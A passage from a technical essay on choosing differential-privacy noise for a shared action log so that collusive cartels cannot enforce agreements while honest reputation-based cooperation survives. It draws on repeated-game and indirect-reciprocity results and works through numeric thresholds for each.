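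The theorem holds at any fixed discount factor, but it gives only the direction of the change. Aoyagi and Fréchette point out that this makes it hard to test directly. For their experiments, they derive an explicit relation between noise and the best payoff. The theorem also applies to honest partners with the same payoffs, so their set of possible agreements shrinks along with the cartel's.

Blackwell's ranking leaves many pairs of logs unranked, and average accuracy is a poor way to choose between them. For example, suppose one log publishes an entry every round, at ε = 0.5, on whether both sellers obeyed, and 62% of its entries are true. A second log reports the same thing at ε = 2, but only in a random tenth of rounds, and publishes nothing in the rest. A reader who trusted its entries and tossed a coin in the blank rounds would be right only 54% of the time overall. Yet sellers with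 a δ of 0.88 could keep 92% of their surplus with the second log and none with the first.

Kim and Obara prove the general point for very patient players, who can ignore the blank rounds and wait for a sharper signal. An operator who left most rounds blank and added less noise to the others would therefore make collusion easier. The limit on ε has to hold for every entry, including rare ones.

### Cartels outside the bound

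Members can also act on information that is not in the log. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that private strategies, which depend on a player's own past actions as well as the public signals, can sometimes make better use of the information. A cartel using them might therefore earn more than the bound allows.

Evidence from the Joint Executive Committee, an American railroad cartel of the 1880s, also suggests caution about the model. Ellison's 1994 study, as summarised by Aoyagi and Fréchette, found collusive behaviour close to the monopoly level and identified several triggers for price wars. But the estimated threat of price wars was too weak to deter cheating, and Ellison found signs of secret price cuts, which Green and Porter's model does not predict.

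The largest gap in this analysis is that it leaves out punishments that fall only on the suspect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that the folk theorem holds even with noisy public signals if those signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's. A log with a separate entry for each agent makes that distinction possible at any ε above zero, so a cartel that can target its punishments may survive noise that would make price wars worthless.

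## The noise at which no collusive agreement can be enforced

Targeted punishment, which falls only on the member whose record looks bad, wastes less than a price war and can survive more noise. Ruling it out requires a stricter limit on ε, which tightens as the members become more patient. For the two sellers in the running example, the better of two theorems gives a limit of about 0.13 when δ = 0.9 and 0.04 when δ = 0.99, compared with 0.405 for price wars. The theorems are fully proved, but nobody has tested the thresholds calculated from them on a working log.

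### Paying the other seller instead of fighting

At ε = 0.4, undercutting raises the chance of a bad entry by 19.7 percentage points, so a bad entry must reduce the seller's later payoffs by about 1.01 to cancel the 0.2 gain from undercutting. If the sellers impose that loss through price wars, false alarms cost each of them at least 0.41 per round, slightly more than the 0.4 they earn from colluding.

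Now suppose a seller with a bad entry gives the other seller future business worth 1.01. Seller A still loses an average of 0.41 per round to false alarms about itself, but gains 0.41 per round from false alarms about B. These payments cancel out over time, unlike the losses from price wars, which add up.

In the two-action example, if A holds the price while B undercuts, A earns 0.8 less than under the agreement and B earns only 0.2 more, so the loss and gain cancel only partly. Sellers that can divide sales more finely would waste less. Even in the example, the folk theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin implies that sellers who are patient enough can each earn as close to 0.8 as they like, at any ε above zero. No single ε can therefore stop all targeted cartels, however patient they are.

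Large cartels seem to enforce their agreements by punishing individual violators. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) describes the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel whose more than 7,000 members make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. The federation monitors each member's sales, and producers who break its rules can face searches, fines and the seizure of their syrup or even their farms. Members do not appear to obey out of fear of a general price war.

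### The most that one entry can deter

Pai and colleagues prove a limit that covers every kind of punishment. It requires payoffs between 0 and 1. Measure the future by a member's average payoff per round from the next round on, which must also lie between 0 and 1. Let W be the expected value of that average if the member obeys now, and W′ its expected value if the member cheats now. Cheating gains g in the current round, which has weight 1 − δ, and changes the future, which has weight δ. The member obeys only if

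(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(W − W′).

Later play can depend on the member's action only through the signal, so differential privacy keeps W′ at or above e^(−ε)W − γ. Since W is at most 1 and 1 − e^(−ε) is at most ε, the difference W − W′ is at most ε + γ, which gives

g ≤ (δ/(1 − δ))(ε + γ).

If the right-hand side is small, players can gain very little by deviating in any round, so they play an approximate equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round. In the sellers' game, undercutting gains at least 0.2 whatever the other seller does. So with γ = 0, neither seller will ever hold the agreed price if ε is below 0.022 at δ = 0.9, or below 0.002 at δ = 0.99.

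This limit is cautious, partly because it assumes a punishment could cut a seller's payoff from 1 to 0 permanently. The real sellers can always earn 0.4 by undercutting, and neither can average more than 0.9 while leaving the other at least 0.4. Cheating also raises the chance of a bad entry by only about ε/2. With both corrections, the same argument gives thresholds of 0.089 and 0.008.

The theorem covers agreements that the price-war calculation left out, including those in which members base their actions on their own past actions as well as the public log, or make threats they would not want to carry out. Pai and colleagues also allow each player to see a different signal. The players must then come close to a correlated equilibrium, in which each player's action is a best response given its private information. This makes no difference to the two sellers, since undercutting is always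 better in a single round. However, when the signals differ, the privacy limit applies to all of them together, so separately randomised copies of an entry would have to share one budget.

### What a seller learns from its own sales

The theorem assumes that a player can learn no more about the others from its own payoff than from the signal, which would be hard to satisfy with two sellers. A seller that holds the price earns 0.8 if the other also holds it and nothing if the other undercuts, so it could normally tell from its earnings at once what the other did.

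To prevent this, the seller's takings would have to depend on the other's noisy entry instead of the other's action, while keeping the same averages. At ε = 0.133, takings would have to be about 12 higher after a good entry than after a bad one, which is 15 times the real difference. Roth's stricter version of the assumption also requires these signal-based payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. No log of randomised entries can meet that condition here, because a payoff that is never negative and averages zero must always be zero. The seller would then earn nothing even when the other held the price.

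The assumption is easier to meet in a large market, where one rival hardly affects anyone's earnings. In a small market, the thresholds apply only if agents can't work out a rival's price from their own sales or from other sources outside the log.

### Incentives averaged over the game

Pai and colleagues calculate how much a single entry could deter if everything afterwards depended on it. A cartel can arrange this for one round but not for every round, because if A's first-round entry decided the rest of the game, A's later entries would deter nothing.

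Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore measure incentives over the game as a whole. Their theorem is

deviation gain ≤ √[(δ/(1 − δ)) × detectability × payoff variance].

All three quantities are averages over the actions that the agreement produces, with later rounds discounted. Detectability, written χ², is the measure of a log's informativeness mentioned earlier. Cheating changes each signal's probability by some proportion, and χ² is the variance of that proportion when the member obeys. Payoff variance measures how much a member's payoff per round varies over the course of the agreement.

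The proof treats variation in payoffs as a limited resource. To deter cheating in one round, the cartel must make the member's future depend on the signal. The variance this adds to the member's average future payoff must be at least

((1 − δ)/δ)² × g²/χ².

A less informative signal therefore requires the member's prospects to vary more, but they can vary only as much as the payoffs the member eventually receives. Adding up this requirement over all rounds and comparing the total with the variance of those payoffs gives the theorem.

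The limit holds for every Nash equilibrium, whether the signals are public or private. It holds even if only a neutral mediator sees the signals and privately recommends an action to each player, so a cartel could not avoid the limit by hiring a coordinator to read the log and issue instructions.

For a yes/no entry that is true with probability p, the prisoner's dilemma example in Sugaya and Wolitzky's paper gives a detectability of (2p − 1)²/(p(1 − p)). Substituting p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) for randomised response gives

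χ² = (e^(ε/2) − e^(−ε/2))² = 4 sinh²(ε/2).

The square root of detectability is therefore 2 sinh(ε/2), which is very close to ε when ε is small. Payoffs between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the sellers can hold the agreed price throughout only if

0.2 ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ)) × sinh(ε/2).

The table compares the two theorems for the sellers' game with γ = 0.

| δ | Pai and colleagues rule out collusion below | Sugaya and Wolitzky rule out constant collusion below | True entries at the higher threshold |
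|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.133 | 53.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.0020 | 0.040 | 51.0% |
| 0.999 | 0.0002 | 0.013 | 50.3% |

The operator needs much less noise under the averaged limit, particularly against patient members. Each time 1 − δ falls by a factor of ten, the history-by-history threshold also falls by a factor of about ten, but the averaged threshold falls by a factor of only a little over three.

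Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) explain the difference by imagining that the group periodically reviews each member's performance. Suppose a cartel reviews A's last 100 entries and punishes A if more than half are bad. If the noise is heavy, about half will be bad whatever A does, with a standard deviation of 5, so one more bad entry changes the verdict about 8% of the time. In a review of 10,000 entries, the standard deviation is 50 and one more bad entry changes the verdict about 0.8% of the time. Members who are a hundred times more patient can wait for the longer review and impose a punishment a hundred times as large. But each entry is then only a tenth as likely to change the verdict, so the deterrent grows only tenfold.

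### From constant to occasional collusion

The averaged thresholds in the table rule out only a cartel that holds the price in every round. If a cartel holds the price in only some rounds, the theorem, with payoff variance set at 1/4, limits how often it can do so. At ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.9, for example, each seller could hold the price in at most 9% of rounds.

However, sellers that collude only occasionally cannot reach a variance of 1/4, which requires earning 0 half the time and 1 the other half. They earn 0.4 nearly all the time, so their payoffs barely vary. If the calculation uses their actual payoffs, it rules out even occasional collusion when ε is below 0.165 at δ = 0.9 or 0.050 at δ = 0.99. Undercutting is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, so any reward for colluding today has to come from later collusion, and below these thresholds that reward is too small.

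A cartel that always earned 0.8 per seller would have no payoff variance and therefore no way to deter cheating. Noise prevents any cartel from keeping all of its surplus, though the loss can be small. At ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.9, an agreement enforced by price wars would keep none of the surplus. The theorem limits a targeted agreement to about 94% of it, and the sellers may not be able to reach that limit.

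Gaussian noise was the weaker defence against price wars, but it is the stronger one when measured by detectability. If the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 3.54 to individual entries, detectability is 0.083 with Gaussian noise and 0.144 with Laplace noise, so the Gaussian log leaves less room for agreements that use every reading. An operator worried about both kinds of punishment cannot choose the noise by its standard deviation alone.

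### When cooperation becomes possible

Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse to the limit on incentives, which alone does not show that a cartel will succeed above it. The near-converse applies to public logs whose entries depend separately on each player's action. Players can reach almost any payoffs that improve on the one-shot equilibrium if detectability and the probability of each signal are both large enough relative to 1 − δ. The condition on signal probability excludes agreements that rely on signals too rare to appear before discounting makes them irrelevant.

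The theorem therefore confirms that cooperation requires detectability to scale at least with 1 − δ. For randomised response, detectability is roughly ε², so the ε that separates failure from success scales roughly with the square root of 1 − δ. The exact threshold is less certain, because the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ that guarantees success is much larger than the one below which cooperation must fail.

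Sugaya and Wolitzky measure this gap in a prisoner's dilemma where players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and its partner loses 1. When rounds are very short, a ratio of detectability to 1 − δ of at least 2 is necessary for players to average 0.9 each, and a ratio of about 339 is sufficient. At δ = 0.9999, these ratios correspond to ε values of roughly 0.014 and 0.18. If rounds are short enough for the result to apply, a cartel facing an ε of 0.18 could keep 90% of its surplus through targeted punishments. Price wars in that game yield nothing at any ε below 0.69.

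An operator can use the lower boundary as a guarantee against enforceable collusion if it knows how patient the members are and the assumptions hold. Between that boundary and the level where cooperation is certainly possible, the theory does not determine whether a particular cartel will survive.

### Larger groups

A larger cartel is not necessarily harder to monitor. Sugaya and Wolitzky's paper on many players begins with a group that sees one yes/no signal showing whether anyone cheated. If members never make mistakes, this signal can support cooperation in a group of any size, because it changes when even one member cheats.

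The result depends on members never cheating by accident. If each member sometimes does, a large group will almost always contain somebody who has cheated, so one more cheat will rarely change the signal. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the information needed then grows in proportion to the number of members, N.

A log's channel capacity, C, is the greatest average reduction in uncertainty about what the members did that a reader can get from one round of signals. If (1 − δ)N/C is large, the average member can gain very little by deviating, so the group does little more than it would in a single round. The result requires some independent randomness in each member's outcome and a limit on how much payoffs can vary. It applies only to the average member, so a few members may still have strong reasons to deviate.

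For a log of separate entries, total capacity grows with the number of agents. At ε = 0.4, each randomised entry carries at most 0.028 bits, so entries from 1,000 agents carry at most about 28 bits per round. At ε = 0.04, they carry at most about 0.3 bits. The information per member stays the same as the cartel grows, so a larger cartel doesn't help the operator.

A noisy total is different because its capacity stays below a fixed limit however many members contribute to it, so 1/(1 − δ) must grow at least in proportion to N for cooperation to survive. In *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (1980), Green similarly found that firms in a market with many participants are not visible enough to sustain the collusion Stigler described, unless they have extraordinarily precise information. Sabourian extended this work in 1990.

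According to Pai and colleagues, both studied games in which only the overall distribution of actions matters, and Green considered only trigger strategies. Both proved results in the limit as the number of players grows, without saying how many players are enough. Their measure of one player's influence corresponds to differential privacy with ε = 0, so γ alone bounds that influence.

The newer theorems can be used to calculate how large a market must be for the noise to rule out collusion. In the earlier example, a log publishes the fraction of sellers undercutting, with Laplace noise on a scale of 5 percentage points. If payoffs still lie between 0 and 1, undercutting gains a seller 0.2, and δ = 0.99, Pai and colleagues' limit rules out collusion only in a market of about 9,900 sellers or more. The averaged limit rules out constant collusion with about 500 sellers.

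### Random audits

An operator might instead publish exact entries for a few agents chosen at random. Sugaya and Wolitzky study such a scheme, in which each member has an independent chance of being audited in every round. Patient members can cooperate if (1 − δ)N log N/C is small enough. This condition and the one under which cooperation must fail differ only by the factor log N, so random audits support cooperation in a large group almost as well as any log with the same amount of information could.

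Random audits are a poor defence against cartels. Auditing each agent with probability γ satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and a slack of γ, but a small γ is more useful to a cartel than an equally small ε. If members occasionally make mistakes, detectability is proportional to γ under an audit scheme and to ε² under randomised response. As members become more patient, the operator must therefore reduce γ in proportion to 1 − δ, where δ is their discount factor, to prevent collusion, but needs to reduce ε only in proportion to √(1 − δ).

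For the two sellers at δ = 0.99, randomised response at ε = 0.04 prevents any collusion. Exact audits with a probability of 0.04 would allow full collusion if the sellers made no mistakes, because a 0.005 chance of detecting a seller who breaks the agreement is enough to enforce it.

### Why large groups need targeted punishments

Price wars become much less effective as a cartel grows, even if the log has a separate entry for every member. Suppose ε = 1, g is still 0.2 and π is still 0.4 for each member, and all the members start a permanent price war when the number of bad entries reaches some threshold. With the best threshold, two members need a δ of at least 0.83 and ten members need 0.976. A hundred members need about 0.9999999, which means caring about payoffs millions of rounds away.

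With 100 obedient members, about 27 entries are bad in an average round, with a standard deviation of 4.4. One cheating member adds less than half a bad entry on average. If the threshold is near 27, the cartel is constantly at war, and one member's behaviour makes little difference. The best threshold is 49, which obedient members reach by chance only about twice in a million rounds. One member's cheating raises that to about three in a million, which would deter only extremely patient members.

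Sugaya and Wolitzky prove the general result for agreements in which members' future payoffs all move together along a line, including those enforced by ordinary price wars. These agreements provide a real incentive only if 1/(1 − δ) grows almost exponentially with the number of members. More accurate reporting does not remove this requirement, because members' own outcomes are still random. A large cartel therefore has to rely on punishing individuals.

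Targeting individuals does not guarantee cooperation either. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) consider large groups that can reward and punish individuals but may include some who always take the same action. Cooperation fails if that action earns more than the population's average payoff. For instance, if some people in a large population never contribute to a public good, the others will not voluntarily pay for it, even when the group can direct monetary rewards at individuals. A large cartel could face the same problem if some sellers undercut regardless of what the others do. The operator cannot count on this when a cartel has only two or three sellers, so it has to rely on noise.

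## How much noise a reputation can survive

A reputation can sort agents by showing clients which suppliers usually deliver, and it can deter suppliers from failing to deliver because future clients will read their records. Sorting can still work under heavy noise if the record is long enough, because random errors average out. Deterrence depends on how much one more entry changes an agent's prospects, so a long record helps only if agents care about the distant future. In a simple model where an agent gains five times as much from being helped as it loses by helping, deterrence fails when there is enough noise to put ε below about 0.4. That figure and the others below come from models, not measurements.

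### Sorting by long records

Suppose a client wants to tell a supplier that keeps 95% of its promises from one that keeps 50%. The operator flips each entry by randomised response. The chance that an entry is true exceeds the chance that it is false by

(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Correcting for the flips means dividing by this difference, so with n entries the standard error of the corrected delivery rate is at most

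1/(2√n × tanh(ε/2)).

A standard error of 0.15 is a third of the gap between the two suppliers. At that level, a client that sets its cutoff halfway between them, at 72.5%, misjudges either supplier about 7% of the time. The table shows how long a record must be to achieve this standard error.

| Log | Entries needed | Time at ten jobs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 11 | 1 day |
| ε = 2 | 19 | 2 days |
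| ε = 1 | 52 | 5 days |
| ε = 0.4 | 290 | 4 weeks |
| ε = 0.04 | 28,000 | 7.6 years |

Telling similar suppliers apart takes much longer. The gap between a 95% supplier and a 90% supplier is a ninth as large, so the client needs 81 times as many entries, or about 23,000 at ε = 0.4.

If most suppliers are honest, most of the errors fall on honest suppliers. If one supplier in ten is unreliable and a client has a 7% error rate, about 39% of the suppliers it rejects are good, and fewer than 1% of those it accepts are unreliable. Rejecting good suppliers does little harm to a client that needs only one, but those suppliers lose business.

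Averaging also assumes that an agent's behavior stays the same. An owner can replace the software behind an agent overnight, and a record that took seven years to build would then describe a program that no longer runs. Heavy noise therefore suits busy agents that rarely change.

### Privacy for a whole history

These figures assume single-action privacy, which allows every new entry to add information. Under whole-history privacy, the two inequalities that Kairouz and colleagues proved for false alarms and missed cheats apply to an agent's entire record. Adding them together, with γ = 0, gives

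false alarm + missed cheat ≥ 2/(1 + e^ε).

The reader's advantage is the chance of accusing a cheat minus the chance of accusing an honest agent, which equals 1 minus the left-hand side. It therefore cannot exceed tanh(ε/2), however many entries the log contains. At ε = 1, a reader deciding whether a supplier always delivered or never did, when both are equally likely, will guess correctly at most 73% of the time. A reader could reach the same 73% from a single randomised entry with the same ε.

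For the client to misjudge only 7% of reliable suppliers and 7% of unreliable ones, the total ε would have to be at least 2.6. The operator would also have to use all of it on the question of whether a supplier is reliable, for instance by replacing the record with a single randomised verdict of "reliable" or "unreliable". Whole-history privacy is meant to stop readers from learning a person's habits, but a client sorting suppliers is trying to learn their habits.

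### Deterrence by the last entry

Biologists and economists study deterrence among strangers as indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps one stranger and a different stranger later rewards it. In the simplest version, an agent can give up c to give another agent a larger benefit b. When the first agent later needs help itself, the potential helper looks at the first agent's last noisy entry and helps only if that entry is good.

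Helping raises the chance of a good entry by tanh(ε/2), so it pays only if

b × tanh(ε/2) ≥ c, or equivalently ε ≥ ln((b + c)/(b − c)).

| b/c | Smallest ε at which helping pays | Honest agents with a good entry at that ε |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.405 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 51% |

The 0.405 in the second row happens to match the price-war threshold for the two sellers because of the numbers chosen. The last column shows that noise does harm even where deterrence works. At b/c = 5 and ε = 0.405, every agent behaves well, yet helpers turn away 40% of them because of false entries.

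This simplified calculation ignores discounting and honest mistakes, and it assumes that helpers read only one entry. If agents discount the next round by a factor of 0.9, the threshold at b/c = 5 rises to 0.45.

Patient agents can do better with longer records. Suppose b/c = 5 and ε = 0.2, where the last entry alone is too weak a deterrent. Helpers now look at the share of good entries among an agent's last 100. Their chance of helping rises steadily from 0, when that share is ten percentage points below the usual level, to 1, when it is ten points above. One extra good entry then raises the chance of help by five points in each of the next 100 rounds, for a total of five extra acts of help. Helping raises an agent's chance of getting that entry by about 10 percentage points, so the agent gains about half an act of help, worth 2.5 times the cost of helping. But it has to value benefits up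 to 100 rounds away, and honest agents receive help only about half the time.

Under whole-history privacy, no such improvement is possible. An agent that always refuses to help saves c each time, while its chance of receiving help at any moment falls by at most tanh(ε/2). If c is greater than b × tanh(ε/2), the agent is better off always refusing, whatever rule the helpers follow.

### Why anyone would refuse help

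The simple model also assumes that helpers turn away agents with bad entries. Refusing saves c, but if the log records it like any other refusal, it damages the refuser's own reputation. When the log is accurate enough to make helping worthwhile, that applies even to helping agents with bad records, so agents have no reason to fear a bad record.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, recognised this drawback in the model that started much of this research. Each player has an image score, which rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. A player's strategy is the lowest score at which it will help another player, and successful strategies leave more offspring. In a simulation with 100 players and b/c = 10, the whole population came to help anyone with a score of zero or more within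 166 generations. With random mutations, cooperation came and went in endless cycles, because unconditional helpers spread by chance among the discriminating players and were then exploited by defectors.

Nowak and Sigmund also showed that if a player knows a stranger's score with probability q, cooperation can be stable only if q > c/b. Randomised response amounts to publishing the true entry with probability tanh(ε/2) and the result of a coin toss otherwise, so the two conditions have the same form. The situations differ slightly, because Nowak and Sigmund's players assume that a stranger whose score they don't know is good, whereas a coin toss makes half of such strangers look bad.

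Their condition also requires an average of more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds per generation. At b/c = 10, this threshold is 1.2 rounds with full information, 3 at q = 0.2 and 21 at q = 0.11, so agents need many more rounds as q approaches the limit. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. A shared log avoids this effect of group size because every agent can read every entry.

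Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, object that image scoring relies on players helping some partners and refusing others while exactly indifferent between the two, so a small change in payoffs would destroy the arrangement. Their alternative counts how often an agent appears to have cheated. Two agents cooperate if both counts are below a tolerance K, and otherwise both cheat.

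The tolerance K is hard to set because agents with clean records can cheat safely for a long time if it is too high, and noise eventually gets every agent condemned if it is too low. At ε = 0.4, an honest agent collects ten bad entries in about 25 rounds, and one that always cheats collects them in about 17.

Clark and colleagues find that these rules can support cooperation when lives are long and noise is small, provided that a player gains sufficiently less by cheating a cooperator than by cheating a cheat. The condition is g/π < l/(π + l), where l is the loss from cooperating with a cheat. For the two partners in the earlier example, l is 0.4 and both sides equal one half, so they are exactly on the boundary.

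### What the entry leaves out

More elaborate rules can pass that boundary, but they are still limited when records show only an agent's own actions. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, call such records first-order. They prove that if g is at least as large as l, the only equilibrium in which every agent strictly prefers its prescribed action is one where everybody always cheats. The condition holds in the helping game, where refusing saves c whatever the other agent does. An agent's record suffers equally whether it exploits an honest partner or refuses to be exploited by a cheat, so first-order records cannot be used to discourage the first and encourage the second.

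When l exceeds g, the immediate gain from cheating is larger against a cheat than against a cooperator. In that case, first-order records can support nearly full cooperation if either g < π or l/π > g/π + (g/π)². The partners in the example meet the first condition. However, this result applies as noise becomes very small and lives become very long.

The same paper contains an inequality that shows how much noise is too much. Let f be the chance of a flipped entry and x the share of agents whose records tell them to cheat. In the case that Clark and colleagues work through, the agent with the best record cooperates only with cooperators. Without agents who cooperate even with known cheats, sustaining cooperation then requires

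(1 − 2f) × x(1 − x)/[f(1 − x) + (1 − f)x] > g/π.

For the partners in the example, the right-hand side is one half. At f = 10%, the left-hand side peaks at one half, when a quarter of agents are cheats, and with more noise it never gets that high. Adding agents who cooperate with everyone would not help in this game. Cooperation therefore requires f below 10%, which means an ε above 2.2, and longer lives do not relax this limit. The limit is much stricter than the simple model suggested.

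Agents can escape it if they have a punishment they would not be tempted to use otherwise. Clark and colleagues give the example of an option to leave, which makes both sides worse off than cooperating. Nobody wants to leave an honest partner, so only cheating needs to count against an agent in the log. They also consider markets in which only one side is tempted to cheat, such as suppliers serving clients. In these markets, trigger strategies can always support the efficient outcome when noise is small and lives are long. A supplier with too many bad entries expects clients not to trust it, so it delivers nothing worthwhile, which gives clients a reason to avoid it.

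The simple threshold therefore fits hiring better than it fits mutual help. In hiring, c can be read as what a supplier saves by doing a bad job, and b as what its next contract is worth. A client that declines to hire has broken no promise and gets no bad entry. Real agents may also refuse to cooperate when they have no strict reason to refuse. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested usually cheated a partner who had just cheated, even though theory did not require it.

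The conditions that favour cooperation change if owners can delete entries. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) considers first-order records from which players can erase signals. In the prisoner's dilemma, no equilibrium that survives small random changes in payoffs then includes cooperation if even one player gains no more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector (g ≤ l). The partners in the example meet this condition. If g is greater than l for both players, some cooperation can survive among agents with intermediate lifespans. This reverses the pattern for permanent records, where a large l relative to g makes cooperation possible.

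### Judging an action by its context

Another solution is to record enough about each encounter to distinguish justified refusals from selfish ones. Clark and colleagues show that it is enough to record the partner's action alongside the agent's own. With these second-order records, little noise and long lives, strict equilibria can support full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma. Each action then appears in two agents' records, so the operator should use the same random draw for both copies to avoid using its privacy budget twice.

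Other rules depend on the partner's reputation. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) found that one of them, Stern Judging, emerged in simulated evolution. Under this rule, an agent earns a good reputation by helping a good agent or refusing to help a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Simple Standing is more lenient and gives a good reputation for either action towards a bad agent. Under both rules, refusing a bad agent saves c without harming the helper's reputation, so helpers are strictly better off refusing.

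Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derive how much error such rules can tolerate. They assume a very large population in which everyone sees the same reputations, good or bad. An agent's next chance to help replaces its reputation, and on average it needs help once before then, so a good reputation is worth exactly b under these two rules. Both are stable if and only if

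b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μ_e)(1 − ε_DC)].

Here μ is the chance that an agent gets the wrong reputation, μ_e the chance that it fails to help when it means to, and ε_DC the chance that a refusal looks like help. ε_DC is an error rate, unrelated to the privacy parameter ε. If the only errors are the operator's random flips, 1 − 2μ equals tanh(ε/2), and the condition becomes the simple threshold derived above. The simple model's noise threshold is therefore correct, provided that reputations take context into account.

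Ordinary mistakes leave less room for added noise. If agents fail to help 5% of the time and 10% of refusals pass for help, the threshold at b/c = 5 rises from 0.405 to 0.48. Glynatsi and colleagues confirmed their formula numerically and found that, of the eight best-known cooperative rules, one called Staying tolerates the most error. Under Staying, an agent's reputation doesn't change when it meets somebody with a bad reputation, so reputations last longer and matter more. With random flips alone, Staying lowers the threshold at b/c = 5 only to about 0.37.

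The threshold is higher in the partners' game, where both agents act at once. If they follow Stern Judging and care almost equally about the present and the next round, they need an ε of about 1.2. The hardest case is an agent with a false bad entry, which can recover its reputation only by cooperating with a partner that is cheating it. Doing so lowers its payoff by 0.4, twice the gain from cheating a cooperator. Still, 1.2 allows considerably more noise than the 2.2 required with first-order records.

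Glynatsi and colleagues also let agents give up some of their own payoff to harm those with bad reputations. Harsher treatment makes a good reputation more valuable, so cooperation can survive more noise, but the noise also leads agents to punish innocent ones. Suppose b is 5, c is 1, and an agent can give up 1 to make another lose 5. The threshold falls from 0.405 to about 0.20. Just above that value, 45% of agents have a bad reputation at any time, even though all of them follow the rule. The two agents in an encounter then lose a combined 0.5 on average. They would get zero if all agents ignored the log and never helped or punished anyone.

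### One public record or many private opinions

The results for Stern Judging depend on everyone agreeing about who is good. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption and lets each player form its own opinion from what it happens to see. IST Austria, where most of the team worked, reported that previously successful strategies did not lead to lasting cooperation in this model and in most cases did not evolve at all.

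One disagreement about a reputation leads to another. Suppose A thinks C is bad and B thinks C is good. If A refuses to help C, A believes the refusal was justified, but B now thinks A is bad. Anyone who later helps A will look good to some observers and bad to others.

Stern Judging shows how far this can go. Let h be the share of agents that a typical observer considers good, and suppose observers' opinions are independent. An observer approves of a helper's decision when the two agree about the recipient, unless an error with probability f reverses the judgement. Therefore

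h = (1 − f)[h² + (1 − h)²] + 2f × h(1 − h).

For any f above zero, the only solution between 0 and 1 is one half. An agent that never helps anyone also looks good to half the observers, so reputation no longer rewards helping. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about private judgement under this rule. It compares private judgement with an institution that uses a threshold to combine several observers' views into one public reputation for each agent.

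Image scoring avoids the problem because it ignores the recipient's reputation. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) notes that reputations under this rule change in the same way whether judgement is public or private. But image scoring gives helpers no strict reason to refuse, and the rules that do give one need agreement about reputations.

Incomplete information may also do more damage when reputations are simply good or bad. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, reputations and levels of help vary by degrees, and missing observations mainly affect how the population settles down, without changing whether cooperation is stable. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, by contrast, q must exceed c/b.

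A shared log can provide the agreement that Stern Judging needs, even if its entries are often wrong. If the operator flips an entry once and shows everyone the result, an innocent agent may lose help for a round, but all readers agree that refusing to help it was justified. If each reader instead received a separately randomised copy, they would disagree about who deserved help, and Stern Judging would fail even with very little noise. Agents would have to judge one another by the published entries, because using private experience would bring the disagreements back.

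## Whether one noise level can stop cartels and spare honest cooperation

A single noise level can stop cartels and spare honest cooperation only if cartels fail at a lower noise level than honest cooperation does. The argument for this is that cartels need the log to catch members who cheat, enough noise makes their agreements unenforceable, and honest exchange can tolerate more noise than that. The operator must also know both limits well enough to set the noise between them. Cartel members who can see one another's prices elsewhere don't need the log, so the calculations here assume they can't. All the thresholds come from models rather than measurements in working markets.

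### The range in the simple models

In the helping game, an agent gives up c to provide a benefit b, and helpers read only its last entry. Helping pays if e^ε − 1 is at least 2c/(b − c). A cartel that relies on price wars fails if e^ε − 1 is at most g/π. A range of noise levels meets both conditions only if

2c/(b − c) < g/π.

For the two sellers, g/π is one half, so honest exchange must be worth more than five times its cost. If it is worth ten times its cost, any ε between 0.20 and 0.405 works. The next table adds cartels that can target their punishments. Its last three rows rule out an agreement that holds the price in every round.

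| Cartel the operator wants to stop | ε must be below | b/c must be above |
|---|---|---|
| Price wars only, any patience | 0.405 | 5 |
| Any punishment, δ = 0.9 | 0.133 | 15 |
| Any punishment, δ = 0.99 | 0.040 | 50 |
| Any punishment, δ = 0.999 | 0.013 | 160 |

The sharper calculation for these sellers, which rules out even occasional collusion, lowers the 50 to about 40. Ordinary mistakes raise the 5 in the top row to nearly 6 if agents fail to help 5% of the time and 10% of refusals are mistaken for help.

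Even when honest cooperation survives the noise, it loses much of its value, because helpers who read the last entry in an agent's record turn away 43% of honest agents at ε = 0.3 and 49% at ε = 0.04.

Which row applies depends on how cartels punish. Harrington's *How Do Cartels Operate?* (2006), which draws on about 20 European Commission decisions, describes cartels that monitored prices and, more importantly, sales, and that used buy-backs to compensate members. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, give a reason for such payments. In the markets they model, firms see one another's sales but not their prices. Punishments that treat all members alike cannot sustain any collusion in these markets, but payments from firms above their quota to firms below it can. They say recent cartels in vitamins and in lysine, an animal feed additive, operated with this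 kind of information. An operator who sets ε just below 0.405 is therefore relying on members to punish through price wars, even though payments would be cheaper for them.

### The same game with honest players

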